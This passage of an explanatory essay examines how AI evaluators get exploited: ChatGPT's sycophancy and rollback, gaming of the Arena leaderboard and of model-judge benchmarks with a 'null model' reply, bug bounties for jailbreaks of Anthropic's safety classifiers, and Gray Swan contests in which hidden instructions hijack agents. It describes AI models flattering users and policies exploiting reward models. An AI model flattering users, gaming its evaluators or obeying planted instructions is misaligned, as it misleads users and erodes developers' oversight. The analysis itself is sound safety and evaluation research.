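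The rollback also removed only part of the problem. OpenAI returned to a version from late March that its chief executive, Sam Altman, had called too sycophantic as well. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the company didn't go back further because it would have lost improvements in mathematics, science and coding. Hundreds of millions of people kept using a model that still flattered them, but no longer in a way embarrassing enough for OpenAI to withdraw it.

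OpenAI reduced the flattery in GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025 and was better at recognising users in distress. Some users complained that it was cold and said they felt as if they had lost a friend. In October, the head of ChatGPT told employees that the safer version wasn't connecting with users and that OpenAI faced more competitive pressure than ever. One of the company's goals was to increase daily users by 5% by the end of the year. OpenAI also began letting customers choose a friendlier personality.

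OpenAI announced that it would withdraw GPT-4o on 13 February 2026. Users' protests had already saved the model from retirement once, and Fortune (2026) reported that users were protesting again, partly because they found the newer GPT-5.2 cold. Only 0.1% of ChatGPT's users still used GPT-4o every day, which Fortune estimated to be about 100,000 people.

They may be no more typical of customers than the people who mocked HH. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants talked to either GPT-4o or GPT-5.2 without knowing which. They rated GPT-5.2 as 0.18 points more useful and 0.12 points more enjoyable on the 5-point scales. A company can apparently make a model more popular by improving it in other ways, so a less flattering model won't necessarily have fewer customers.

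Competition doesn't seem to be making models steadily more sycophantic either. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the same 60 opening messages to 54 other models from eight companies. Every model gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it, but this imbalance did not trend significantly upward among models released since 2024.

Cheng and colleagues doubt that market forces alone will fix the harm sycophancy does, because users prefer sycophantic models and return to them. That seems right for moderate flattery. Customers punished OpenAI for an extreme version, but most of the experiments suggest they would also rate a model lower if it were noticeably franker than its rivals. Nobody had a comparable reason to keep the goblins, so OpenAI could remove them without losing users. The main obstacle was finding out where they came from.

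## Leaderboards scored by voters and model judges

OpenAI controlled the reward signals that led ChatGPT to mention goblins and flatter users, so it could repair them once it knew the cause. Developers don't control the evaluator on a public leaderboard, and a flaw in it can give one of them an advantage over its rivals. The best-known leaderboard is Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, which began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. Willison (2025) wrote in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena* that by April 2025 people were judging billions of dollars of investment by its scores.

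### From votes to a ranking

A visitor to Arena types a prompt, reads replies from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. Arena turns the votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry formula, which developers also use to train reward models. Here each score belongs to a whole model instead of a single answer. Arena stretches the scale to resemble chess ratings, on which a lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1:

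P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^−((score of A − score of B) / 400))

A 100-point lead means winning 64% of votes, and a 10-point lead means winning 51.4%. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (Hays, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that the first-ranked model won only 58% of votes against the 20th, a lead of 56 points. If the models in between were evenly spaced, neighbours would be about 3 points apart, so a small error in a model's score could move it several places.

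Collecting enough votes for a new model can take weeks or months. Automatic benchmarks are faster because a model judge replaces the voters. *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (Zheng, Pang and colleagues, 2024) describes three that used a version of GPT-4 as the judge. On AlpacaEval 2.0, the judge compared a model's answers to 805 prompts with those of a reference model. Arena-Hard-Auto used the same method with 500 harder prompts. On MT-Bench, the judge gave each answer a score out of 10, across 80 questions. Developers used these benchmarks widely because they were cheap and ranked models much as Arena's voters did.

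### The best of 27 equal models

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025), the most detailed criticism of Arena, examined records of 2 million votes on 243 models from 42 developers. It found that some developers tested many unreleased models on Arena under made-up names, then published a score only for the one they chose to release. Meta tested 27 in March 2025, shortly before it released Llama 4. Google tested 10 between January and March, and academic laboratories tested none.

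This would help a developer even if all its variants were equally good. When the models are evenly matched, a score based on n votes has a random error with a standard deviation of roughly 347/√n points, or 11 points after 1,000 votes, the minimum Arena requires before it lists a model. The more variants a developer tests, the more this error is likely to raise the highest score.

| Equally good variants | Expected highest score, in standard deviations above the true score | In points, with 1,000 votes each | In points, with 3,000 votes each |
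|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 | 4 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 17 | 10 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 22 | 13 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 25 | 14 |

With 27 variants, the developer could expect to gain about 22 points, or seven places on the evenly spaced leaderboard above.

Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of a model on Arena. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models between them. Arena replied that the margins of error overlapped, so the scores didn't really differ. That is correct, but a developer who can publish the higher score and hide the lower one still benefits from the chance difference.

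Arena's other reply is stronger. Arena estimated the gain at only about 11 points for 50 variants with 3,000 votes, close to the 14 in the table, and noted that it shrinks as new votes come in. If the luckiest of 27 variants starts with 1,000 votes and then collects 9,000 more, its gain falls from 22 points to about 2. Arena also objected to a simulation in which testing 10 variants raised the best score by about 100 points, because the result depended on how much variation Singh and colleagues assumed. The random error would have to be about 65 points for chance alone to produce that gain, which is six times the error expected from 1,000 votes.

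But a developer's variants are rarely identical. Singh and colleagues also entered two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,059 and 1,097. Some of that gap may be luck too, but if voters really prefer one version, its lead will persist as new votes come in. Arena considers testing several variants a benefit because it helps developers find their best model. Whether it does depends on how well votes measure quality. Choosing the variant that voters like most is best-of-n selection with voters as the evaluator. As in Gao and colleagues' experiments, a little selection probably improves quality, but heavy selection increasingly favours whatever voters overrate.

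### Who gets the data

Developers also learn from competing, because they see the prompts Arena sends to their models. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of all data and Google 19.2%, while 83 models with downloadable weights had received 29.7% combined. LMArena's earlier rules, the *Chatbot Arena Policy*, also let developers who tested an unreleased model see up to 20% of the votes.

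To measure the effect of training on Arena data, Singh and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model three times, changing only how much of the training data came from Arena. They used a model judge to compare each version with Llama 3.1 8B on Arena-Hard-Auto's prompts, and also tested each version on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects.

| Share of training data from Arena | Wins against Llama 3.1 8B | MMLU score |
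|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The model scored much higher with the judge on Arena-style prompts but no higher on the exam. Arena objected that no humans voted in this experiment, so it doesn't show how much a model would gain on the real leaderboard. The gain may not all be exploitation, since training on questions that people ask could make a model more useful to them. But some of it could come from familiarity with the test, because 7.3% of the prompts that Singh and colleagues received from Arena in December 2024 reappeared word for word in January.

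### The Llama 4 that nobody could download

In April 2025, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick appeared on Arena in a version labelled "Experimental". Meta had customised this version to appeal to human voters, and it wasn't the one the public could download. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), Arena said Meta should have made this clearer. Arena published more than 2,000 of the comparisons, added the downloadable version to the leaderboard and promised to change its rules.

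The votes for the experimental model were genuine, but people could learn little from them about the model they could use. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (rules as of April 2026) now prevents this substitution by requiring a developer who wants a public score before release to confirm in writing that the model is identical to the one it will release. If the two differ, Arena removes the model until it can test the public version.

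The rule doesn't stop a developer from releasing the version it tuned for voters. People tend to prefer chatbots that flatter them, so releasing that version could be worse for users than the substitution was.

### A reply that answers nothing

A reply that answers nothing can fool a model judge. In 2024, Zheng and colleagues entered a "null model", a program that gives the same reply to every prompt, in benchmarks scored by model judges. They designed the reply to confuse the judge, without looking at the benchmarks' prompts.

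| Benchmark | Null model | Best verified real model |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0, adjusted for length | 86.5% | 57.5% |
| Arena-Hard-Auto | 83.0% | 82.6% |
| MT-Bench | 9.55 out of 10 | 8.96 out of 10 |

Simpler replies that only praised themselves won less than 1% of the time on AlpacaEval, so the judge wasn't easy to fool by accident. A person would reject the winning reply at a glance, so the trick works only where nobody reads the answers. However, Zheng and colleagues warn that a determined cheat could make it less obvious.

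AlpacaEval already had a defence against a different exploit. Judges tend to prefer longer answers, so developers could raise their scores by making models wordier. Length control estimates how much of a win is due to length and leaves that part out of the score. In simplified form:

observed lead = difference in quality + γ × difference in length

The fit estimates γ from the data. If a model wins 64% of comparisons, its observed lead is 100 points. If its extra length accounts for 60 of those points, the adjusted lead is 40, equivalent to winning about 56% of comparisons.

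Length control raised the null model's win rate from 76.9% to 86.5% because its reply was short. Two other defences also failed. Zheng and colleagues tested keeping the judge's exact instructions secret and publishing only paraphrases. With Llama 3 as the judge, a reply designed using the paraphrases still won 92.1% of the time when the judge used the real instructions. A filter for improbable text let through an earlier version of the reply, which won 76.8% of the time.

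Arena similarly adjusts for the style of a reply, which limits how much a model can gain from presentation. But in August 2025 it found that style affected votes differently when models searched the web, and it stopped adjusting for style on its search leaderboard while it studied the difference. An adjustment can also go too far, because extra length or a tidy list sometimes makes an answer more useful.

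### What Arena repaired

Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records its changes since July 2025. The table also includes the rule that followed the Llama 4 episode.

| Repair | Problem it addresses | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on repeated prompts, July 2025 | A few common prompts count too much | Developers can still train on typical prompts |
| Removal of votes after a user asks a model to identify itself, July 2025 | Voters favour a model they recognise | Models can be recognisable from their writing |
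| Removal of votes from users with abnormal voting patterns, September 2025 | Arbitrary votes | A careful cheat may look normal |
| "Preliminary" label on models tested before release, September 2025 | Lucky scores from testing many variants | Developers can still pick the variant that voters like best |
| Written confirmation that the tested and released models match, in force by April 2026 | Substituting a different model | The released model may itself be tuned for voters |
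| Corrections for two voting biases, May 2026 | Voters favour the reply on the left, or the company whose model they were already talking to | Biases that Arena hasn't measured |

Readers can see from the "preliminary" label that a score may be inflated by luck, but the label does not correct the score. Arena originally proposed keeping the label until a model had 2,000 new votes. If those votes were added to an original 1,000, the best of 27 equally strong variants would still score about 7 points too high when the label was removed.

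In June 2026, Arena launched a separate leaderboard for agents, which scores behaviour during tasks instead of relying only on votes. One of its measures, steerability, was the share of a model's mistakes that it fixed after a user corrected it. A model that made 20 mistakes and fixed 16 would have scored 80%, while one that made two and fixed one would have scored 50%. Arena changed the measure in September so that getting things right the first time also counts. In October it replaced simple rules for detecting failed computer commands with a model judge. The judge should make fewer of the mistakes that the rules made, but developers can now exploit a model judge's weaknesses.

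### Flaws that remained in November 2026

*Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) shows that some of Arena's weaknesses come from the Bradley-Terry formula. When every pair of models meets equally often, the formula ranks them by their average win rate, so a model's position depends on which other models take part. For example, if model B beats model A 60% of the time, B ranks first when they are the only two. If model C joins, A ranks above B when A's win rate against C is more than 20 percentage points higher than B's.

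| | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | | 40% | 90% | 65% |
| B | 60% | | 60% | 60% |
| C | 10% | 40% | | 25% |

A now ranks first, even though B still beats both of the others and nobody's preferences have changed. Those preferences contain no cycle, so a money pump would not work on them. A developer could still exploit the ranking by entering extra models that its own model beats more easily than its rivals do.

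Fleisig and colleagues simulated this, along with dishonest voting and choosing prompts that suit one model, on a public data set of about 100,000 Arena votes on 55 models. Each method could lift a model by up to 15 or 20 places, and all three together by up to 45. Fewer than 2,000 dishonest votes were enough to lift a model two or three places. A dishonest voter has to know which models are competing, but Fleisig and colleagues could often identify them from ordinary replies, so Arena's filter for questions about a model's identity wouldn't prevent this.

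Their results contain no evidence that anyone has manipulated Arena this way. They added the votes directly to the data, so the simulation doesn't show how many Arena's filter for abnormal voters would catch. The live leaderboard would also take many more votes to move, since people had submitted more than 10 million by June 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*).

A better ranking rule could remove some of these incentives. Hays and colleagues prove that entering copies of a model can benefit a developer even when every voter is honest, because each copy is another chance to score high by luck. They propose that developers rank their own models. If the votes contradict that ranking, the models involved all receive the lowest score among them.

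If two identical copies of a model would score 1,510 and 1,495, a developer that can't predict which will score higher has a 50% chance of ranking that one first. If it does, its top model keeps the 1,510. Otherwise, both get 1,495. The top model's average score is 1,502.5, the same as a single copy's expected score, so the second copy brings no benefit. This method works only if every entry is public. Arena's April 2026 rules don't require that, and they have no step in which developers rank their models.

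### Why contestants don't mend the ranking

A developer that discovers a way to gain 20 points can use it to climb several places. If it reports the flaw and Arena fixes it, the developer loses the 20 points and gains nothing, unless its rivals were using the same trick. Competition therefore rewards developers for exploiting the ranking. A developer that refuses to exploit a flaw may fall behind one that does, and the flaw remains.

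Contestants have a reason to expose flaws that help their rivals more than themselves. Several researchers at Cohere, which competes on Arena, co-wrote *The Leaderboard Illusion*. They began investigating after noticing that one of Cohere's models seemed to appear in fewer comparisons than its rivals' models, and then learned that other companies were testing several variants privately. Arena denied favouring anyone and said it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models. Cohere's interest helps explain which flaws came to light, though it doesn't make the findings wrong. No large developer gains much by complaining about a flaw that helps them all about equally, such as voters' taste for flattery.

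### Do rankings compete for trust?

Competition between leaderboards might give their owners the missing incentive to repair them. If people stop believing a leaderboard, developers have less reason to care about their place on it.

Arena has a business to protect. In September 2025 it began selling detailed evaluations to developers and other companies, and by June 2026 it had annualised revenue of $100 million. In October it raised $200 million at a valuation of $3.1 billion, according to IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026). Announcing the deal, Arena said the world needed a neutral third party to test AI and that it was taking on that role. It had also corrected the two voting biases after finding them in its own data, so owners sometimes fix flaws without a scandal.

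But the companies that pay Arena include the developers it ranks. These developers may want an accurate private report on their models' weaknesses, but each also wants a high public rank. Criticism hasn't obviously hurt Arena's business, as its revenue more than tripled between December 2025 and June 2026. Arena's main disclosure reforms came after the Llama 4 episode and *The Leaderboard Illusion* had made its problems public, and they mostly address the practices people had complained about.

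Developers still use Arena heavily. Constantin writes that every major laboratory does, and the 2026 changelog lists preview versions from Alibaba, Baidu and Microsoft, among others. But the scores may be a poor measure of how capable the best models are. In the standings for 16 to 22 November, reported in IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with 1,527 points. Anthropic's new Claude Fable 5.2 was seventh with 1,503, the same score as Claude Opus 4.6, which had joined the leaderboard in February. Only 2 points separated seventh place from tenth, and a 2-point lead means winning 50.3% of votes. IT之家 cautions that the ranking reflects users' preferences rather than absolute ability.

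Users can switch to other rankings, but may find it hard to tell which are more reliable. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) contrasts Arena with leaderboards such as Scale AI's, whose owner chooses the test questions privately. Secret questions are harder to train on, but they also make flaws harder for outsiders to find. Singh et al. and Fleisig et al. could criticise Arena in detail partly because it publishes some of its votes. A more secretive ranking could attract less criticism and seem more trustworthy without being any harder to exploit.

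Building a better ranking is also difficult. In *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma*, Lambert (2026) observes that developers know much more about raising scores than anyone knows about creating meaningful benchmarks for the most advanced models. Competition for trust probably makes Arena repair embarrassing or easily fixed flaws, but it hasn't ended private testing. The April 2026 rules still let a developer privately test many variants, with the results going only to that developer.

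## Bug bounties and red-team contests as paid search

A developer that discovers a flaw in a leaderboard can gain more by exploiting it than by reporting it. A bug bounty changes this incentive by paying outsiders to report flaws to someone who can repair them. Software companies have long offered bounties for ordinary bugs, such as those that let one customer read another's data. AI developers now also pay people to attack some of their learned evaluators. Training a policy against an evaluator is also a search for flaws, but it doesn't produce a report of them.

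### When a bounty attracts a searcher

Someone who searches only for money will enter a bounty programme if

chance of being paid × payment > cost of searching

Suppose there is a 50% chance that a system has a certain flaw, and a 40% chance that an expert would find it in a week if it exists. The expert's overall chance of success is 20%. If the expert could earn $4,000 elsewhere that week, a $15,000 bounty isn't enough to make the search worthwhile, because it would pay only $3,000 on average. The bounty would have to exceed $20,000.

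A searcher is less likely to be paid when others are searching too. Anthropic's public bounty policy, for example, rewards only the first report of a flaw that its staff can reproduce. If several equally skilled experts search independently, each additional one makes the search less profitable for the rest, so a given bounty can support only a limited number of them.

| Bounty | Experts who find it worth searching | Chance that they find the flaw if it exists | Chance that it exists if nobody reports it |
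|---|---|---|---|
| $15,000 | 0 | 0% | 50% |
| $30,000 | 2 | 64% | 26% |
| $45,000 | 5 | 92% | 7% |

A higher bounty attracts more search, so if it goes unclaimed, that is better evidence that the flaw doesn't exist. But this applies only to flaws that the programme pays for. A report about one of the developer's systems outside the programme's scope earns nothing, however high the bounty, so a lack of reports leaves the chance of a flaw there at 50%. A higher bounty might even draw experts away from that system.

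Real searchers can only guess their chances of success, and many also work for reputation or out of curiosity. Some will therefore search even when the pay is lower than the formula requires.

### Anthropic's bounties on its safety classifiers

Anthropic's safety classifiers are language models that monitor conversations with its chatbot, Claude, and block help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. An exploit here is a harmful exchange that the classifiers fail to block. A jailbreak is a method of getting past a model's safeguards, and a universal jailbreak works on nearly every question in a field.

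Anthropic first offered up to $15,000 for universal jailbreaks of a classifier system it had not yet released. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) reports the results. Anthropic invited 405 of 800 applicants, and about 183 actively participated. They spent an estimated 4,720 hours trying to get answers to ten forbidden questions. None of their 113 reports answered all ten questions with even half the detail that an unguarded model would give.

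Anthropic paid $95,000, including almost $3,000 for filling in surveys. The bounties averaged about $20 an hour, or between $12 and $28 given the uncertainty about the hours. Experts who could earn much more elsewhere had little financial reason to take part unless they expected to do far better than average.

The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, too much for a usable product. An evaluator that rejects almost everything is hard to exploit, so we can learn little from a bounty result without knowing the refusal rate.

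Anthropic then built a version that refused far fewer harmless requests and let the public attack it for a week in February 2025. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a post about the same research, 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on it. Four participants got through all eight questions, all in the last two days, and one of them used a universal jailbreak. Anthropic paid the four $55,000 in total, or about $15 for each of the 3,700 hours.

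We can't tell how much the lower refusal rate contributed, because the questions and the participants had changed too. The test also made the search easier. Participants got feedback on their progress from an automatic grader, and Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged all week. In ordinary use, it could have investigated suspicious accounts and updated the classifiers.

Anthropic later raised the top reward to $25,000 (*Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*) and then to $35,000. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) compare four systems that bounty hunters attacked. They count a flaw as serious if one method gets answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, each with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answer.

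| System | Attempts | Serious flaws | Flaws per million attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for questions and answers | 695,000 | 13 | 19 |
| One classifier that reads both together | 226,000 | 2 | 9 |
| A cheap classifier, then a stronger one for suspicious cases | 569,000 | 5 | 9 |
| Production system | 198,000 | 1 | 5 |

The classifiers seem to have improved, but these counts are too small to rank the last three systems. Even if the production system were no better than the one above it, hunters would have found at most one flaw in 198,000 attempts about half the time. Better evidence of progress is that the three later systems together had 8 serious flaws in 993,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the first.

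An unclaimed prize can also be misleading. No bounty hunter found a universal jailbreak for the third system in the table, but experts outside the programme did, with considerable effort and automated tools. Their success shows that the bounty hadn't attracted the most effective search, but not how many more flaws there were.

### Flaws in the grader and around the classifier

A bounty programme needs its own evaluator to decide who gets paid. In the first programme, a language model graded each answer against a rubric. Sharma and colleagues found that the most successful participants had mainly exploited this grader rather than the classifiers, much as a policy in training exploits whatever raises its score. Long answers, for instance, could earn points through length alone.

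The grader also made mistakes in the public test. It refused to grade about 1% of submissions, and Anthropic estimates that regrading would have changed the outcome for 0.26%. In later campaigns, Anthropic raised the rewards for universal jailbreaks, lowered them for narrower ones, and paid extra for more detailed answers, which made payments better reflect how dangerous a jailbreak was.

Some safeguards fail because of ordinary software bugs. One report in the first programme looked like a universal jailbreak, but the classifier's output was correct, and Anthropic traced the failure to an error in how it had connected the classifier to the model. Programmers can fix such errors without retraining anything.

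Anthropic's classifiers for biological weapons were switched off during 133 million exchanges with contractors, according to *Anthropic Risk Report* (Constantin, 2026). Someone paid to attack a version of Claude with the classifiers on could not have discovered this, however large the bounty.

### OpenAI's higher rewards and Gray Swan's contest

The largest advertised rewards are for software flaws. In November 2026, OpenAI raised the midpoints of its reward ranges for medium, high and critical flaws more than fourfold on average, according to *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026). It now pays up to $30,000 for a critical flaw in a core product such as ChatGPT, and up to $100,000 for an exceptional one, or $172,000 with bonuses.

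OpenAI had already raised the maximum from $20,000 to $100,000 in 2025, as ITPro's *OpenAI announces five-fold increase in bug bounty reward* reported. The November increase probably matters more to most hunters, because they have a better chance of finding an ordinary flaw than an exceptional one.

OpenAI pays much less for problems with how its models behave. In March it launched a separate safety bounty, mainly for attacks that make its AI agents leak data or take harmful actions (OpenAI, 2026). The technology journalist Tom Quinn reports a maximum of $7,500. The programme excludes ordinary jailbreaks, although OpenAI sometimes runs private campaigns on particular dangers, such as biological weapons.

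OpenAI left model safety problems out of its first bounty in 2023, saying they were "not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed", as quoted in TechRadar's *OpenAI will give researchers up to 20k for finding security flaws*. The safety bounty keeps some of this reasoning, since OpenAI will consider flaws outside its listed categories if they lead directly to harm and have discrete remedies.

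A contest offers a fixed prize pool instead of paying for each flaw. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems, runs contests on a platform called Arena, which is unrelated to the leaderboard of the same name. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) describes an October 2026 competition with $300,000 in prizes from Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI. Participants hid instructions in material that an AI agent would come across during a task, such as a web page, and tried to make the agent follow them.

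A fixed pool limits what the sponsors pay even if their models have many flaws. But each extra contestant reduces the average winnings, which would be $300 if 1,000 people entered.

Money may not attract enough people with the right skills. In Gray Swan's first contest, in 2024, clever participants could usually break the best-protected models within about a day. The top performer was a lawyer from Melbourne. Kahn reports that models have since become much more robust and that testing agents requires more technical knowledge, so fewer people are both able and willing to do it. Because entrants now need more expertise and are less likely to succeed, sponsors have to pay more for the same amount of search.

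### Sparse and dense flaws

Flaws are sparse if repairing the ones people find leaves noticeably fewer, and dense if it hardly changes the number left. Suppose two teams search a system independently, each finds 10 of its flaws at random, and the developer repairs every flaw they report.

| Flaws at the start | Flaws that both teams find, on average | Flaws left |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 2.5 | 22.5 |
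| 10,000 | 0.01 | 9,980 |

In the first case, the repairs remove 44% of the flaws and a new attacker would find the system clearly harder to exploit, while in the second the attacker would notice no difference. A developer doesn't know the total number of flaws, but can estimate it from how often separate searchers report the same one.

The classic evidence about software comes from OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers have long made security a priority. In *Milk or Wine* (2006), Ozment and Schechter traced 140 vulnerabilities found over seven and a half years, 87 of which were already there when the study period began. Developers fixed 39 of these over the first five releases, 33 over the next five and 15 over the last five. The decline suggests that the old flaws were running out, but slowly, as their median lifetime was at least 2.6 years.

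Eric Rescorla's *Is finding security holes a good idea?* had argued the opposite. From his data on other operating systems, he could not rule out that people go on finding flaws in a piece of software at a constant rate for years. Ozment and Schechter chose OpenBSD partly because its developers worked so hard on security, so their result may not hold for less careful projects. *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, by Shi, Zou and colleagues, later extended the OpenBSD study to 22 years and again found that the system had become more secure. It also found that today's developers don't necessarily write safer code than their predecessors, so new versions can bring new flaws.

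A falling number of reports doesn't prove that flaws are running out, because people may have stopped looking. Ozment and Schechter had no data on how many people searched or for how long. Maillart, Zhao and colleagues (*Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?*, 2016) found that each hunter can expect to find only a limited number of bugs in any one bounty programme, and that hunters tend to leave older programmes for new ones. Both effects would reduce the number of reports even if plenty of flaws remained.

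When one hunter runs out of ideas, another with different skills may still find something. OpenAI's new bonuses might help when hunters run out of ideas. Some reward loyalty, which gives experienced hunters a reason to stay, and others reward testing newly launched features.

No safety classifier has a comparable long-term record. Anthropic's bounty hunters attacked a series of different systems, so the falling rate of serious flaws could reflect better designs rather than a shrinking supply of flaws. Cunningham and colleagues don't report how often different participants found the same flaw, which would have helped show whether the supply was shrinking.

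### Why retraining differs from patching

A software patch usually changes only a small part of a program. At least 61% of the code in the last version of OpenBSD that Ozment and Schechter studied had not changed since the first version they studied. Once developers removed a flaw from that code, it was unlikely to return. Patches are sometimes faulty, which Ozment and Schechter had to allow for, but a programmer can usually identify the code responsible.

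A classifier uses the same weights to judge many kinds of text, so retraining it to correct one verdict can change others.

The limit on refusals can make this worse. Developers can't let a classifier block too many harmless conversations, so they block only conversations whose danger score is above a threshold. Suppose a classifier blocks 100 of 100,000 harmless conversations, the most its developer will tolerate. Retraining teaches it to catch a new attack, but it also blocks 40 more harmless conversations that resemble the attack. The developer raises the threshold to get back to 100, and some harmful conversations that scored just above the old threshold now get through.

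Retraining can still improve a classifier overall. Cunningham and colleagues' production system refused 0.05% of ordinary traffic, compared with 0.07% for the first system in their comparison, and had fewer serious flaws per attempt. More training data and a better design can reduce both kinds of error at once. But a developer can't assume that earlier test results still apply after retraining. Fine-tuning made one of Lyu and colleagues' judges more accurate on ordinary answers but much more likely to accept a lone bracket as an answer.

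Under its public bounty policy, Anthropic pays only once for several software vulnerabilities with the same cause, because a single fix should deal with all of them. With a classifier, it may be hard to tell whether two successful attacks have the same cause until the developer has trained against one and checked whether the other still works.

### AI-written reports and cheaper search

Reports that take little effort to produce can overwhelm a bounty programme. GitHub (2026) restructured its programme in July because the queue of reports kept growing. In May, it had written that new tools, including AI, were bringing in more legitimate reports but also many that showed no real security problem. Other companies had the same difficulty, and some had closed their programmes.

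The entry condition, that the expected payout exceeds the cost, explains why people send unchecked AI-written reports. Suppose a report costs $2 to produce and has a 1-in-1,000 chance of earning $5,000. Its expected payout is $5, so sending it is profitable on average. The company has to read about 1,000 of these reports to find a valid one, which takes 500 hours at half an hour each.

GitHub lets hunters use AI, but now requires them to check the results and include a working demonstration of the flaw. It also limits newcomers to four reports on the public programme until they have built up a record. In the example, four reports would bring an average profit of only $12, which might not be worth the trouble of opening an account. GitHub also created a better-paid programme for invited researchers.

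| Severity of the flaw | Public programme | Invited researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Low | $250 | $1,000 |
| Medium | $2,000 | $7,500 |
| High | $5,000 | $20,000 |
| Critical | $10,000 | $30,000 or more |

Participants qualify for the second programme with one critical, two high, four medium or seven low-severity findings. The rules reward skill without excluding newcomers, though a newcomer with an unusual idea that is hard to demonstrate may struggle to get it considered.

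AI also makes genuine search cheaper. Project Glasswing, an Anthropic initiative, helped uncover more than 100,000 software vulnerabilities, according to Reuters' *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* (2026). If a tool cuts the expert's cost from $4,000 to $40 with the same 20% chance of success, any bounty above $200 makes the search profitable on average. But criminals can use similar tools, and finding a flaw doesn't repair it. Anthropic (2026) wrote in October that vulnerabilities were easier to find than ever, yet cyber risk had not fallen enough.

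From January 2027, Anthropic will publish serious vulnerabilities 30 days after reporting them to software developers, instead of 90, according to *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (Zorz, 2026). The company says that different models increasingly find the same bugs, so a flaw is less likely to stay secret. For serious reports that are already more than 90 days old and still unpublished, it is giving developers a final 30 days.

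We would expect more frequent rediscovery if flaws were sparse. But estimating the number of flaws from overlapping reports assumes that searchers work independently. Two AI models with similar training may search the same places and miss the same flaws. They would then keep finding each other's flaws even if many others remained, and the estimate would be too low.

Automated search could also help developers test classifiers, since a program can make far more attempts than a person can. If flaws are rare, the search might find most of them. If they are common, it will produce a long list of successful attacks, useful mainly as training data. How useful the list is then depends on whether correcting one attack also stops similar ones.

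### Which evaluators the programmes cover

Bounties and contests mostly cover what an outsider can reach.

| Programme | What it pays outsiders to attack |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, public | Infrastructure and code |
| Anthropic, by invitation | Safety classifiers guarding Claude |
| OpenAI, security | Software |
| OpenAI, safety | AI agents, protections for secret information, and defences against account abuse |
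| OpenAI, private campaigns | Safeguards against particular dangers |
| Gray Swan | Models and AI agents |
| GitHub | The site's security controls |

None of these programmes names reward models or training graders among its targets. Anthropic's public programme excludes harmful or false answers and gives an e-mail address for reporting them. GitHub doesn't normally treat strange output from a language model as a security flaw if the user chose to give the model untrusted text. OpenAI's safety bounty does cover the signals the company uses to decide whether an account is trustworthy. Some of these signals may come from learned evaluators, but they are used to assess customers rather than answers in training.

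Gray Swan also tests models for AI companies using vetted participants who sign confidentiality agreements, so the public rules are not enough to tell whether anyone has secretly paid outsiders to attack a reward model. Researchers have attacked published reward models, but without a bounty.

A bug bounty can cover a safety classifier more easily than a reward model because an attacker can see when the classifier blocks a conversation. Customers never see the scores a reward model gave during training, only the habits those scores produced. Someone who noticed ChatGPT's goblins could have reported them, but OpenAI's safety bounty probably wouldn't have paid, since the goblins did no real harm.

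Bounty rules for customer-facing systems would also miss many flaws that matter in training. OpenAI accepts an attack that hijacks an agent only if it works at least half the time, but a policy can learn from an exploit that succeeds much less often.

A developer could offer a bounty on a reward model by letting outsiders submit answers and see the scores. People would have to confirm that each high-scoring answer was bad, which takes seconds for gibberish but could take an expert hours for a subtle medical error. At $500 for each confirmed exploit, 190 exploits would cost $95,000, as much as Anthropic's first classifier programme cost.

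The bounty should also depend on how likely the policy is to use the exploit. With a flat bounty, hunters would submit whatever was easiest to find, including strange text that the policy would almost never write. The developer could pay more for exploits that already appear in the policy's sampled answers, but this would undervalue flaws that a later, more capable policy might find.

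## Who pays when an evaluator is exploited

A bounty can bring a flaw to a developer's attention, but the developer still has to decide whether to repair it. That decision depends largely on who the flaw has been harming. In a money pump, the agent that has the flaw (circular preferences) is also the one that loses money. When a policy exploits an evaluator, these roles are split among several parties.

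| | Money pump | Policy trained against an evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Finds the flaw | The trader | The training algorithm, using the policy's answers |
| Makes the mistake | The agent | The evaluator |
| Gains | The trader, who keeps the money | The policy, but only in the sense that training reinforces its exploits |
| Loses | The agent | The developer, users or outsiders |
| Can repair the flaw | The agent | The developer |
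| If nobody repairs it | The agent goes broke | The evaluator goes on giving high scores |

Unlike the trader in a money pump, the policy makes no profit that it could spend or return. The pump stops once the trader's victim is broke, even if the victim has learned nothing. An evaluator has no wealth to lose, so a reward model can keep giving the same exploit full marks indefinitely.

### When a repair is worthwhile for the owner

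The developer that controls an evaluator is its owner. As a rough rule, the owner repairs a flaw if

total loss × share the owner bears × chance that the owner notices > cost of repair

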